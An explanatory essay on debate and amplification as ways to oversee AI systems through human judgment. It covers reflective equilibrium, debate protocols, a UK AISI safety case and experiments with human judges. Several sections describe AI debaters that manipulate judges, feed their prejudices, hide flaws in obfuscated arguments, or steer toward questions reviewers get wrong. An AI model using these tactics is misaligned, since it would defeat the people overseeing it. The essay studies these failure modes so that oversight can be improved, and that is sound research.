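A verdict for Bali may rest on beliefs about the passport, a liking for heat, or both, so it can't be read as simply true or as simply a preference. Interpreting it requires holding either the facts or the values fixed. When everyone agrees on what they want to find out, as with a detective story that has a known culprit, a wrong verdict points to a mistake about the facts or the reasoning. When two judges agree on all the facts and reason equally well, any remaining disagreement reflects their values. Most questions people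 would bring to an assistant fit neither case.

Considered judgment avoids the need to separate facts from values, because a person in the ideal context c\* would have the facts right and would have thought about their values. But a real judge falls short of c\* on both counts, and a single verdict is not enough to tell how much of the shortfall comes from each.

Researchers can still test some verdicts about values. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some under White-sounding names and others under African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a response to otherwise identical résumés. Nobody knows which of these applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree the name should not matter. Researchers could therefore run debates about the same résumé under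 different names and check whether the verdict changes. This would test whether debate removes the bias or whether a debater can exploit it. The test works only for biases people already recognise.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher John Rawls popularized the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, a person starts with judgments they make calmly and confidently, then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises one or the other, and continues until everything fits. Rawls calls the initial judgments "considered", while debate is meant to estimate the judgment at the end of the process. Rawls is also mainly concerned with whether a person's views fit together. Irving and Askell put more weight on removing ignorance and haste, since views can fit together and still rest on false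 beliefs.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to advanced AI. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition extends this from one fact about two boxes to everything humanity might want. The system would act on what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agree. Becoming a better person can change someone's wishes even when they already know the relevant facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies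 killing. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated volition to them as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Debate has to convince a present-day judge, so it can work at short distances and perhaps some medium ones, but not at long ones. This requirement limits what a system can learn from debate, but it also offers some protection, because a system can't win by claiming that a wiser version of the judge would agree.

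Yudkowsky intended his proposal as a starting point from which a system would work out what procedure people really want, and he noted in the essay that part of it had gone out of date within two days. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the proposal for extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target.

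Two 2012 works developed the idea further. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended building machine ethics on ideal preference theories, which define what is valuable by what people would want under better conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to work out what is valuable instead of listing the values. In Christiano's version, a simulated person reflects in an imaginary environment with vast resources, and the system adopts whatever values that person settles on.

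Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the central idea as a utility function:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after ideal reflection

This is J(w, c\*), the same target as Irving and Askell's, applied to whole worlds instead of single answers. A definition like Christiano's can be exact because a long enough computation would produce the number, but no real computer could finish it, so an AI system would have to reason about what the result would be. Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, his formalization was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

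### Iterated amplification

Christiano later worked on iterated amplification, a method that developers can run. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how it builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. Hubinger gives a simple version in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. He writes Amp(M) for the person and model working together. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the person the improved model, and repeat the process.

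Take a first model that imitates a person thinking about a question for ten minutes. Asked where to go on vacation, the person splits the question into five smaller ones, such as whether the passport will arrive and what each trip would cost. They pass these to the model and combine its answers. The result contains six ten-minute stretches of thought, one by the person and five by the model. The next model learns to produce the same result alone, so the person can then call on five models that each do the work of six stretches. If every imitation is perfect, after four rounds the model's answer represents

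1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

stretches, or about 130 hours of thought. Further rounds move closer to the unlimited time in the definition of c\*, although the reflection takes the form of many short efforts instead of one person's long one. A change of mind that depends on living with a question for years might not survive being cut into ten-minute pieces.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic problems and found that it could learn complex behaviour efficiently without an external reward function. Those problems have definite answers, so the results do not show how well the method would work for questions about values.

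Debate is a modified version of amplification. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving describes both as ways of exploring a tree too large for anyone to read. In amplification, a person splits each question into parts, while in debate, an opponent points to the part of an answer most likely to be false and the argument continues there. In the tree of 781 stretches, a debate follows a single path of five stretches from top to bottom. If an opponent strong enough to find any false answer can't find one, the whole tree is sound.

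Amplification and debate fail in different ways. Irving imagines people using amplification to assess a job applicant. None of them wants to be racist, but it never occurs to them to ask whether the applicant's name is affecting their answers, so the bias enters at every step. In a debate, an opponent could raise the question, but only if it is capable enough to find the flaw. If one debater claims that there are no black swans and the world contains exactly one, the other debater has to find it or lose. Irving prefers debate partly because he thinks it requires less of people. A debate about a vacation can open with a proposed destination, such as Bali or Alaska, whereas people using amplification may first have to ask what a good way to decide would be.

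### Does reflection lead anywhere in particular?

Both methods assume that J(x, c\*), the quantity they approximate, has a definite value. It does only if a person's judgment eventually settles as they hear more, and settles in the same place whatever order they hear it in. Neither condition is certain to hold.

A traveller has promised to visit an aunt in Alaska but would enjoy Bali more. If they first hear a good argument that promises should not compete with pleasures, they may dismiss everything said afterwards about beaches. If they first hear that people often keep promises out of guilt when nobody would mind if they broke them, they may dismiss the promise instead. Either way, they eventually hear every argument and know every fact, but their answer depends on which argument came first. In Kovařík and Carey's model, order matters because the judge can take in only so much, and a more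 patient judge would eventually reach the truth. More patience would not settle the traveller's choice, because they have already heard every argument.

Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to remain even at reflective equilibrium, both between individuals and between cultures. They argue that an aligned system does not need an answer to every question. It has to recognise which questions are unsettled, then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or hand the question back to people. If a decision might be catastrophic, the system can wait. They admit that waiting doesn't always work, since a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other, but they believe inaction is usually a good fallback for long-term safety.

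Yudkowsky offers a similar safeguard. His system would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. He later moved the agreement requirements out of the system's starting design because he worried they would make it too hard to improve.

Waiting is a good response when the options stay open. The traveller who waits to choose until they have resolved their feelings about the aunt may find that the passport can no longer arrive in time, which leaves only Alaska. On a larger scale, Irving and Askell describe inaction as matching a world without powerful AI, but this holds only if nobody else is using a powerful system in the meantime.

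The system also has to detect when a question is unsettled. Each version of the traveller is confident, and a developer who saw only one would record a clear preference. Repeating the debate with the arguments in a different order would show that the question is unsettled in this case. But people remember what they have heard, so the developer would need other judges, who may also have different values.

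### Is there a rational self to recover?

Another objection to the definition is that removing someone's biases may produce a different person with different wishes, rather than reveal what they wanted all along. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational entity inside "an error-prone psychological shell". They also cite research suggesting that moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain areas, in which reasoning plays only a "restricted but significant role".

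The traveller's loyalty to their aunt could be one of the things they value most, or it could be the kind of bias towards one's own group that Irving and Askell want to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't distinguish a value from a mistake from behaviour alone. Appealing to considered judgment doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which of the person's habits of thought count as limits.

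A person's approval is weak evidence that a process of reflection was a good one, because almost any process that changes people's values can win their approval afterwards, including one that most people would call brainwashing. The traveller who has come to see promises as sacred will approve of the reflection that led there, and so will the one who now sees them as guilt. Yudkowsky's system would let people decide, by extrapolating their wishes in the way that they would want it to. He acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standards.

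Irving and Askell reply that debate does not depend on a consistent inner self. Two systems can still meaningfully try to convince a judge who relies on intuition and emotion. They are cautious about how well this would work, and say that the concept of reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to real human judgment. Their reply shows that debate could be useful without a perfect theory of the person, but it gives up part of the original claim. Without a definite J(x, c\*), a verdict can't be an estimate of it, so developers need some other reason to prefer the outcome of a debate to the person's first answer. They have one for the passport, because the judge would be annoyed to learn that nobody had mentioned it, but it is much less obvious what the reason would be for the aunt.

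### Good judges, bad judges and a threshold

Even if reflection does settle on an answer, debate might not reach the same one. A person thinking alone decides which doubts to pursue and when to stop, whereas in a debate, systems rewarded for winning will choose whatever arguments persuade the judge. Later experiments have found that rhetoric does influence human verdicts.

The main protection is the opponent, who can point out that the judge is being misled. Whether this works depends on how the judge responds. A judge who would rather not be biased may thank the debater who points out a bias and correct it, in which case training favours debaters that expose bias. Another judge may enjoy hearing their prejudice confirmed and resent the debater who questions it, and training then favours debaters that feed the prejudice.

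Irving and Askell conclude that debate acts as an amplifier. They conjecture that it would give judges above some threshold of ability reasoning power that they lack on their own, but would worsen the biases of judges below it. Askell, who speaks of a threshold of "rationality and goodness", describes a feedback loop. A judge who accepts a correction gives a better signal in the next round, which trains debaters to offer better corrections. The loop can also make the judge less rational and the debaters more manipulative with each round.

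Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention in connection with teams of judges, gives an example of a threshold, which is exactly 50% accuracy per judge. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same majorities are right about 25% and 2% of the time. If the judges share a prejudice, their errors are not independent, so adding judges would help much less than these figures suggest.

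No such calculation exists for debate. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and say that the range between success and failure could be very wide or that the threshold could differ greatly between questions. The second possibility matters most for interpreting verdicts, because the same person could be a good judge of whether a passport will arrive and a poor judge of whether they owe their aunt a visit. The transcripts of the two debates might look equally reasonable.

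A judge can also fail without being biased. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, experts in computer science debated a technical question in front of a lay judge, who misunderstood the question early on. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so the judge believed the liar. In a second trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them chose the honest side. These two debates are weak evidence that the threshold depends on the format as well as on the judge.

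People may be able to cross the threshold with practice. Philip Tetlock's research found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improved forecasts even a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Forecasting has an advantage, though, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Researchers can select judges by their performance on factual questions, but they don't know whether that skill carries over to questions about values. If they select judges by their answers to questions about values, they risk choosing the people who agree with them.

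## Theories that treat human judgment as an oracle

A person may judge some questions well and others badly, and nobody knows in advance which. Some theorists set this problem aside by accepting people's answers to small questions as given, and study how debate could use only a few of those answers to settle much larger questions.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but experts can't read every draft the system produces during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the right answer as the outcome an expert with unlimited patience would reach by following a written procedure for checking each passage and combining the results. They look for a debate that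 reaches the same outcome with very little human time.

The terms in the doubly-efficient debate model come from computer science. An **oracle** answers any question of a certain form in one step, without showing how it got the answer. Here the oracle is human judgment. The **provers** are the two debaters. The **verifier** reads part of the debate, can put questions to the oracle, and decides who won. The provers use the oracle too, but in training they do this by predicting what a person would say, so only the verifier's questions take up people's time. The debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest prover does little more work than the procedure itself requires and the verifier does far less.

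### A rating built from 1,000 judgments

Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims. A person decides whether the evidence supports each one, and the report passes if at least 900 claims are supported. At two minutes per claim, judging them all takes more than 33 hours.

Alice says that 905 claims are supported, so the report passes. The person would accept only 895. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the report, and says 460 for the first half and 445 for the second. Bob predicts that the person would accept 460 and 435, so he disputes the second half. Alice then divides her total for that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after at most ten rounds, they disagree about a single claim. The person spends two minutes on it, finds it unsupported, and Alice loses.

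This debate uses the same halving as the prime-counting debate, but whether a claim counts as supported depends on the person's judgment, while whether a number is prime does not. If the person would wrongly accept 50 weak claims, the correct total by this definition includes all 50. The verdict stands in for the whole computation, including 999 judgments that nobody made, and the debate takes the one actual judgment as given. In the notation used so far, the debate finds the sum of 1,000 values of J, which does not involve V.

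Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates of this kind need only a constant number of human judgments, however long the procedure is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2018 theorem about PSPACE assumed that the honest debater had unlimited power too.

These theories use two debaters because the best-known methods for checking a single powerful prover do not work in general when the computation consults a black-box oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-prover methods to computations that use an oracle, so two competing debaters may not always be necessary.

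*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much the verifier has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that the verifier must inspect to decide correctly. In one protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

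log₂ s + 3

bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 steps. The paper gives a figure of about 20 for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum if the answer depends on every bit, and the formula allows up to 43 for a computation with a trillion steps.

Even 43 bits is very little for a judge to read, but the measure assumes, as the 2018 model does, that the judge makes no errors and the debaters are all-powerful. It also leaves out judgments about values, and how asking people about values would change the total is an open problem.

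### When people disagree

People give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of raters would call it flawed. If Bob challenges her, raters examine the study, and she wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, regardless of which raters are right.

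This version works only if the procedure limits how much small changes in people's answers affect the result. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result must shift by at most K × δ. The number of judgments needed then grows with K². For example, a procedure might pass a report only if people accept all 1,000 claims. If they would accept every one, K is 1,000 and K² is a million, so asking all 1,000 questions would take fewer judgments.

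A constant number of judgments can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The proof requires only that this number stay the same as the procedure gets longer, so it shows how the number of judgments scales but doesn't indicate how many a real debate would need.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the report example, Bob could predict every judgment, so he knew where Alice had inflated her count. His task is harder when he knows that her conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

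For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but whichever he picks is probably free of factors, and she can divide it into ten more. Alice can argue this way without knowing where the flaw is herself.

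Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making Alice write out her full argument in steps that a person could check. For a large piece of software, she would have to document why every part of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the debaters expand only the part they disagree about, and changes Bob's task.

In one protocol, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more reward the further off Bob was. She can also earn reward if his estimates for the subclaims don't fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support.

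Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten statements is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice will probably pick a true statement, so Bob's estimate will be off by 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, he will be off by only 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

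Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough estimates without much more computing power than Alice, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by their definition of stability, the protocol's main assumption.

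Stability is necessary because Bob could also defeat a true argument with small doubts. If he doubts each of 50 steps slightly, the conclusion may look improbable even though no single estimate is far wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one error is enough, so ρ is 50.

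An honest debater can lose despite being right if a single error could overturn her only argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it means rejecting some true claims rather than accepting false ones. For mathematics, where a single error matters, they suggest machine-checked proofs. They also assume that the honest debater, Alice, can answer every subclaim she raises. If she knows the conclusion only from long experience, she may have no such argument.

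Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument is too delicate. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, but at most 49 do. She has then lied about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick from them has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a lie, even if Bob doesn't know which claims are false.

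If an argument has three levels like this and Bob's chance at each is one in four, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. About 190 debates raise this to 95%, and each ends with one human judgment. Checking every branch would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask people questions. For an argument in which ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels and the final questions are all different, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments. They conclude that further progress requires dropping the assumption that human judgment is a black box. In classical computer science, this can mean reading the computation's code, but they doubt that anyone could do the same with a person.

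### What "good human input" requires

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for a system trained through debate to do research inside an AI company. The system would work in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, send back a research paper, and then be reset. The developer would have to defend four claims:

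- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays that low in use, because training continues.
- A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm, because serious sabotage would take too many bad actions.

The claim about training needs what UK AISI calls exploration guarantees. A debater might avoid trying a strong counterargument, so training never reinforces it and people never discover it. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule this out. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. It would be reassuring if the frozen debater's reward did not fall much.

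The claim about errors depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem and on good human input. UK AISI defends it by comparing the debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. Nobody could run M in practice. The developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that those answers are mostly true even when they are slightly wrong.

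The truth of M's answers depends partly on good human input. People's judgments must not be systematically wrong by more than some limit, and the model that simulates people must not differ systematically from them. These conditions limit the gap between V and J and the gap between J and Ĵ, respectively, on the small questions at the ends of the branches.

Testing the people is harder. As with selecting judges, good results on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions, and checks for known biases miss unknown ones. UK AISI also doesn't know how small the error needs to be. Even a careful judge could miss some tricks. For example, a debater might define a term differently in different branches of the debate, and a judge who sees only one small question would not notice.

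UK AISI expects that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case, and it thinks the overall argument is not that strong with current techniques.

The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, and including them would be difficult. An experiment can correct judges who wrongly believe that one way of storing data is faster, but no experiment can show whether the traveller would be wrong to break the promise to the aunt. UK AISI allows "human judgment" to mean an average or a sample of several people's judgments, but someone has to choose those people. If 75% of one panel and 40% of another say that the traveller should keep the promise, M receives different inputs from the two panels, and the right answer may differ too. Considered judgment could replace reality as the standard, but nobody can observe it, and it may not settle on a single answer.

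### Errors that voting does not remove

Judges can also share a bias about facts. Irving gives an example from AI safety research, which many organisations plan to automate with the help of methods like debate. People like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. If the judges share that hope, M gives wrong answers, and a debate that reproduces M perfectly will repeat them.

A majority vote can't remove a shared error of this kind. Condorcet's theorem implies that if most people would misjudge a claim, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. Repeating the debate has the same problem when the same question comes up each time. According to Carro and colleagues, theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues suggests that diverse juries might help, presumably because their members make different mistakes.

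As in the 2018 theory, even rare errors matter because the debaters influence which questions the judges answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. It warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

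Irving's proposal in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may replace people's answers to up to that fraction of questions with anything he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. With ε at 1%, Bob can overturn 10 of the 1,000 judgments about the report. If people would accept 940 claims, the report still passes, but if they would accept 905, it fails.

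To stop Bob from changing his mind to suit each case, Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate and asking that copy which answers to reject. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of the million questions they normally face. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, and every question they ask could be among those 10,000. Developers could instead count errors only among the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe. But they would then have to justify the 1% figure for questions that the debaters may have chosen because people get them wrong.

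One reader of the proposal pointed out the opposite difficulty, that a single debate depends on only a tiny share of the answers to a wide range of questions. If Bob can overturn 10,000 answers out of a million, he can overturn all 1,000 judgments about the report, and Alice can't win however good the report is. The fraction must therefore refer to a range of questions narrow enough for honest debaters to win, and people must also rarely be wrong within that range.

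The same reader asked how anyone could find the right value of ε without known answers. A reply suggested paying teams of experts to spend longer on some of the questions, which would give developers some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. That would show how cautious the system can be while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

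### Whose answers, and combined how

The basic theorems about doubly-efficient debate hold for any oracle, so they don't establish whose judgment a system should consult. For example, if a procedure for choosing a vacation consults the traveller, the debate finds the answer that follows from the traveller's judgments, but it would find the answer that follows from the judgments of the traveller's aunt just as efficiently if the procedure consulted her instead.

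An oracle also gives the same answer, or answers with the same probabilities, every time it is asked the same question, whereas the traveller's answer about the aunt can depend on which argument they heard first. A person who answers one small question is harder to manipulate than one who reads a whole debate, but hears fewer of the arguments that might have changed their mind, so whoever writes M has to include those arguments from the start.

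For the caffeine review, researchers can largely agree on a procedure in advance, but the rule for combining answers can still be wrong. If 40 of 66 supportive papers reuse the same data, each may be sound, but together they provide much less evidence than 40 independent studies. Checking the papers one at a time wouldn't reveal this. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate in its current form may not work for such cases because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence.

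With values, the choice of rule is a moral choice, and the stability requirement favours some rules over others. Suppose a policy affects 1,000 people. The claim that it benefits most of them is stable if the majority is large. The claim that it violates nobody's rights depends on all 1,000 answers, so a single error would overturn it. In the protocol from Li and colleagues, Bob could object that the argument is too delicate, and Alice would lose even if the claim were true, unless she found a more stable argument. The claim that the policy violates somebody's rights needs only one example. A cautious developer might welcome this asymmetry in a safety review, but a system trained this way could more easily defend the claim that a policy benefits a majority than the claim that it wrongs nobody.

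## Human judges on factual and contested questions

All these protocols take people's answers as given, so they leave open how well real people judge a debate. Most experiments that test this use questions with known answers.

### Hiding the text from the judge

The early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters read a story, and the judge, who could not read it, had to answer a question about it from what the debaters said. This gave the debaters an advantage like the one an expert has over a lay person, while the researchers still knew the right answer.

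In the first attempts, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns, which Carro and colleagues report did not improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues allowed longer exchanges about science-fiction stories. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

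Each judge's score was log₂ of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Going from 80% to 90% raised the score by 0.17, about the penalty for three rounds, so judges had a reason to continue only while they were learning something.

For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a single expert argues for an answer that the person can't check. The comparison is harsh on ordinary training, since a chatbot trained that way may be right far more than half the time. The researchers also developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023, four months after the debates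 began, so the two sets of sessions may differ in other ways.

The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled arguers would make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. With GPT-4 arguing in place of people, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models, with human accuracy of up to 88%, as cited in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

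The hidden-text design leaves out much of what makes judging hard. Judges start without an opinion because the stories are fiction, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. Judges lack the text, but a debater can quote the important part. The design doesn't test judges who have the facts but can't follow the reasoning, or who are already sure of the wrong answer. It also includes no questions about what people want.

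### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy and consultancy did not. They wanted judges who already had some belief, right or wrong. They chose ten technologies and wrote ten questions on each. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

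Before seeing these statements, participants said whether they thought anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half in each condition held the correct general belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

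The experiment had a between-subjects design, in which each person judged a single debate or consultancy, so nothing learned from an earlier one could affect their answer. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through the research platform Prolific and kept 507 responses. The counts in the last two columns below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before, after | Confidence before, after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
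|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 58.2, 67.9 | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3%, 48.8% | 57.4, 73.4 | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The last two columns are more informative than the overall accuracy. The debate group happened to start below chance, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only 8.9 points above the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily be chance with groups this small. But people who started with the right answer abandoned it 11% of the time after a debate and 44% of the time after consultancy, a difference that a low starting point can't explain. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it at similar rates, 35% after a debate and 41% after consultancy. Debate's advantage in this experiment was mainly that it made people less likely to abandon a right answer.

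Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did, but it didn't improve their accuracy. A developer who rewarded a single system for leaving people confident would therefore not be rewarding it for making them more accurate. After a debate, confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Across the debate and human discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so training on them alone would discard most of the data.

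Prior belief still mattered after the debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the correct general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one, who were still wrong more often than right. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own. The gap between the groups narrowed from 42 points to 26 with debate, but stayed almost unchanged at 23 to 24 points with consultancy. Debate did not make the group with the false belief less accurate, although the threshold conjecture predicts that effect for sufficiently bad judges.

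The debaters had to defend assigned statements, whereas debaters in the 2018 game choose their own answers. The experiment therefore tests the judges and can't show whether training would lead debaters to open with the truth. The questions were difficult only because the subjects were unfamiliar, and no domain expert checked the statements.

### Do more judges help?

Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

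Most of this gain comes from the debate, since both figures in each pair come from votes. The 62.5% is close to the 61.3% that individuals achieved in a largely overlapping set of responses. Three independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would reach about 67% by majority vote, but 72 groups are too few to tell whether people fell short of that.

Discussing the question did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

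AI models sometimes did worse after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a copy gave up its answer 25.8% of the time when it alone was right and 17.7% of the time when it alone was wrong. Panels of different models, each with an invented background, showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so the improvement could have come from either change.

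### When judges already have an opinion

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes, and to reject a good argument because one dislikes its conclusion. It is a greater danger on contested subjects than on a subject like supersonic aviation, which few people have strong feelings about.

Rahman and colleagues studied how people judged claims about COVID-19 when they could question AI advisers. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and answered again. The advisers could cite both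 reliable sources and misinformation. There were 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and by 4.7 points for sceptics, though the latter difference was not significant. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

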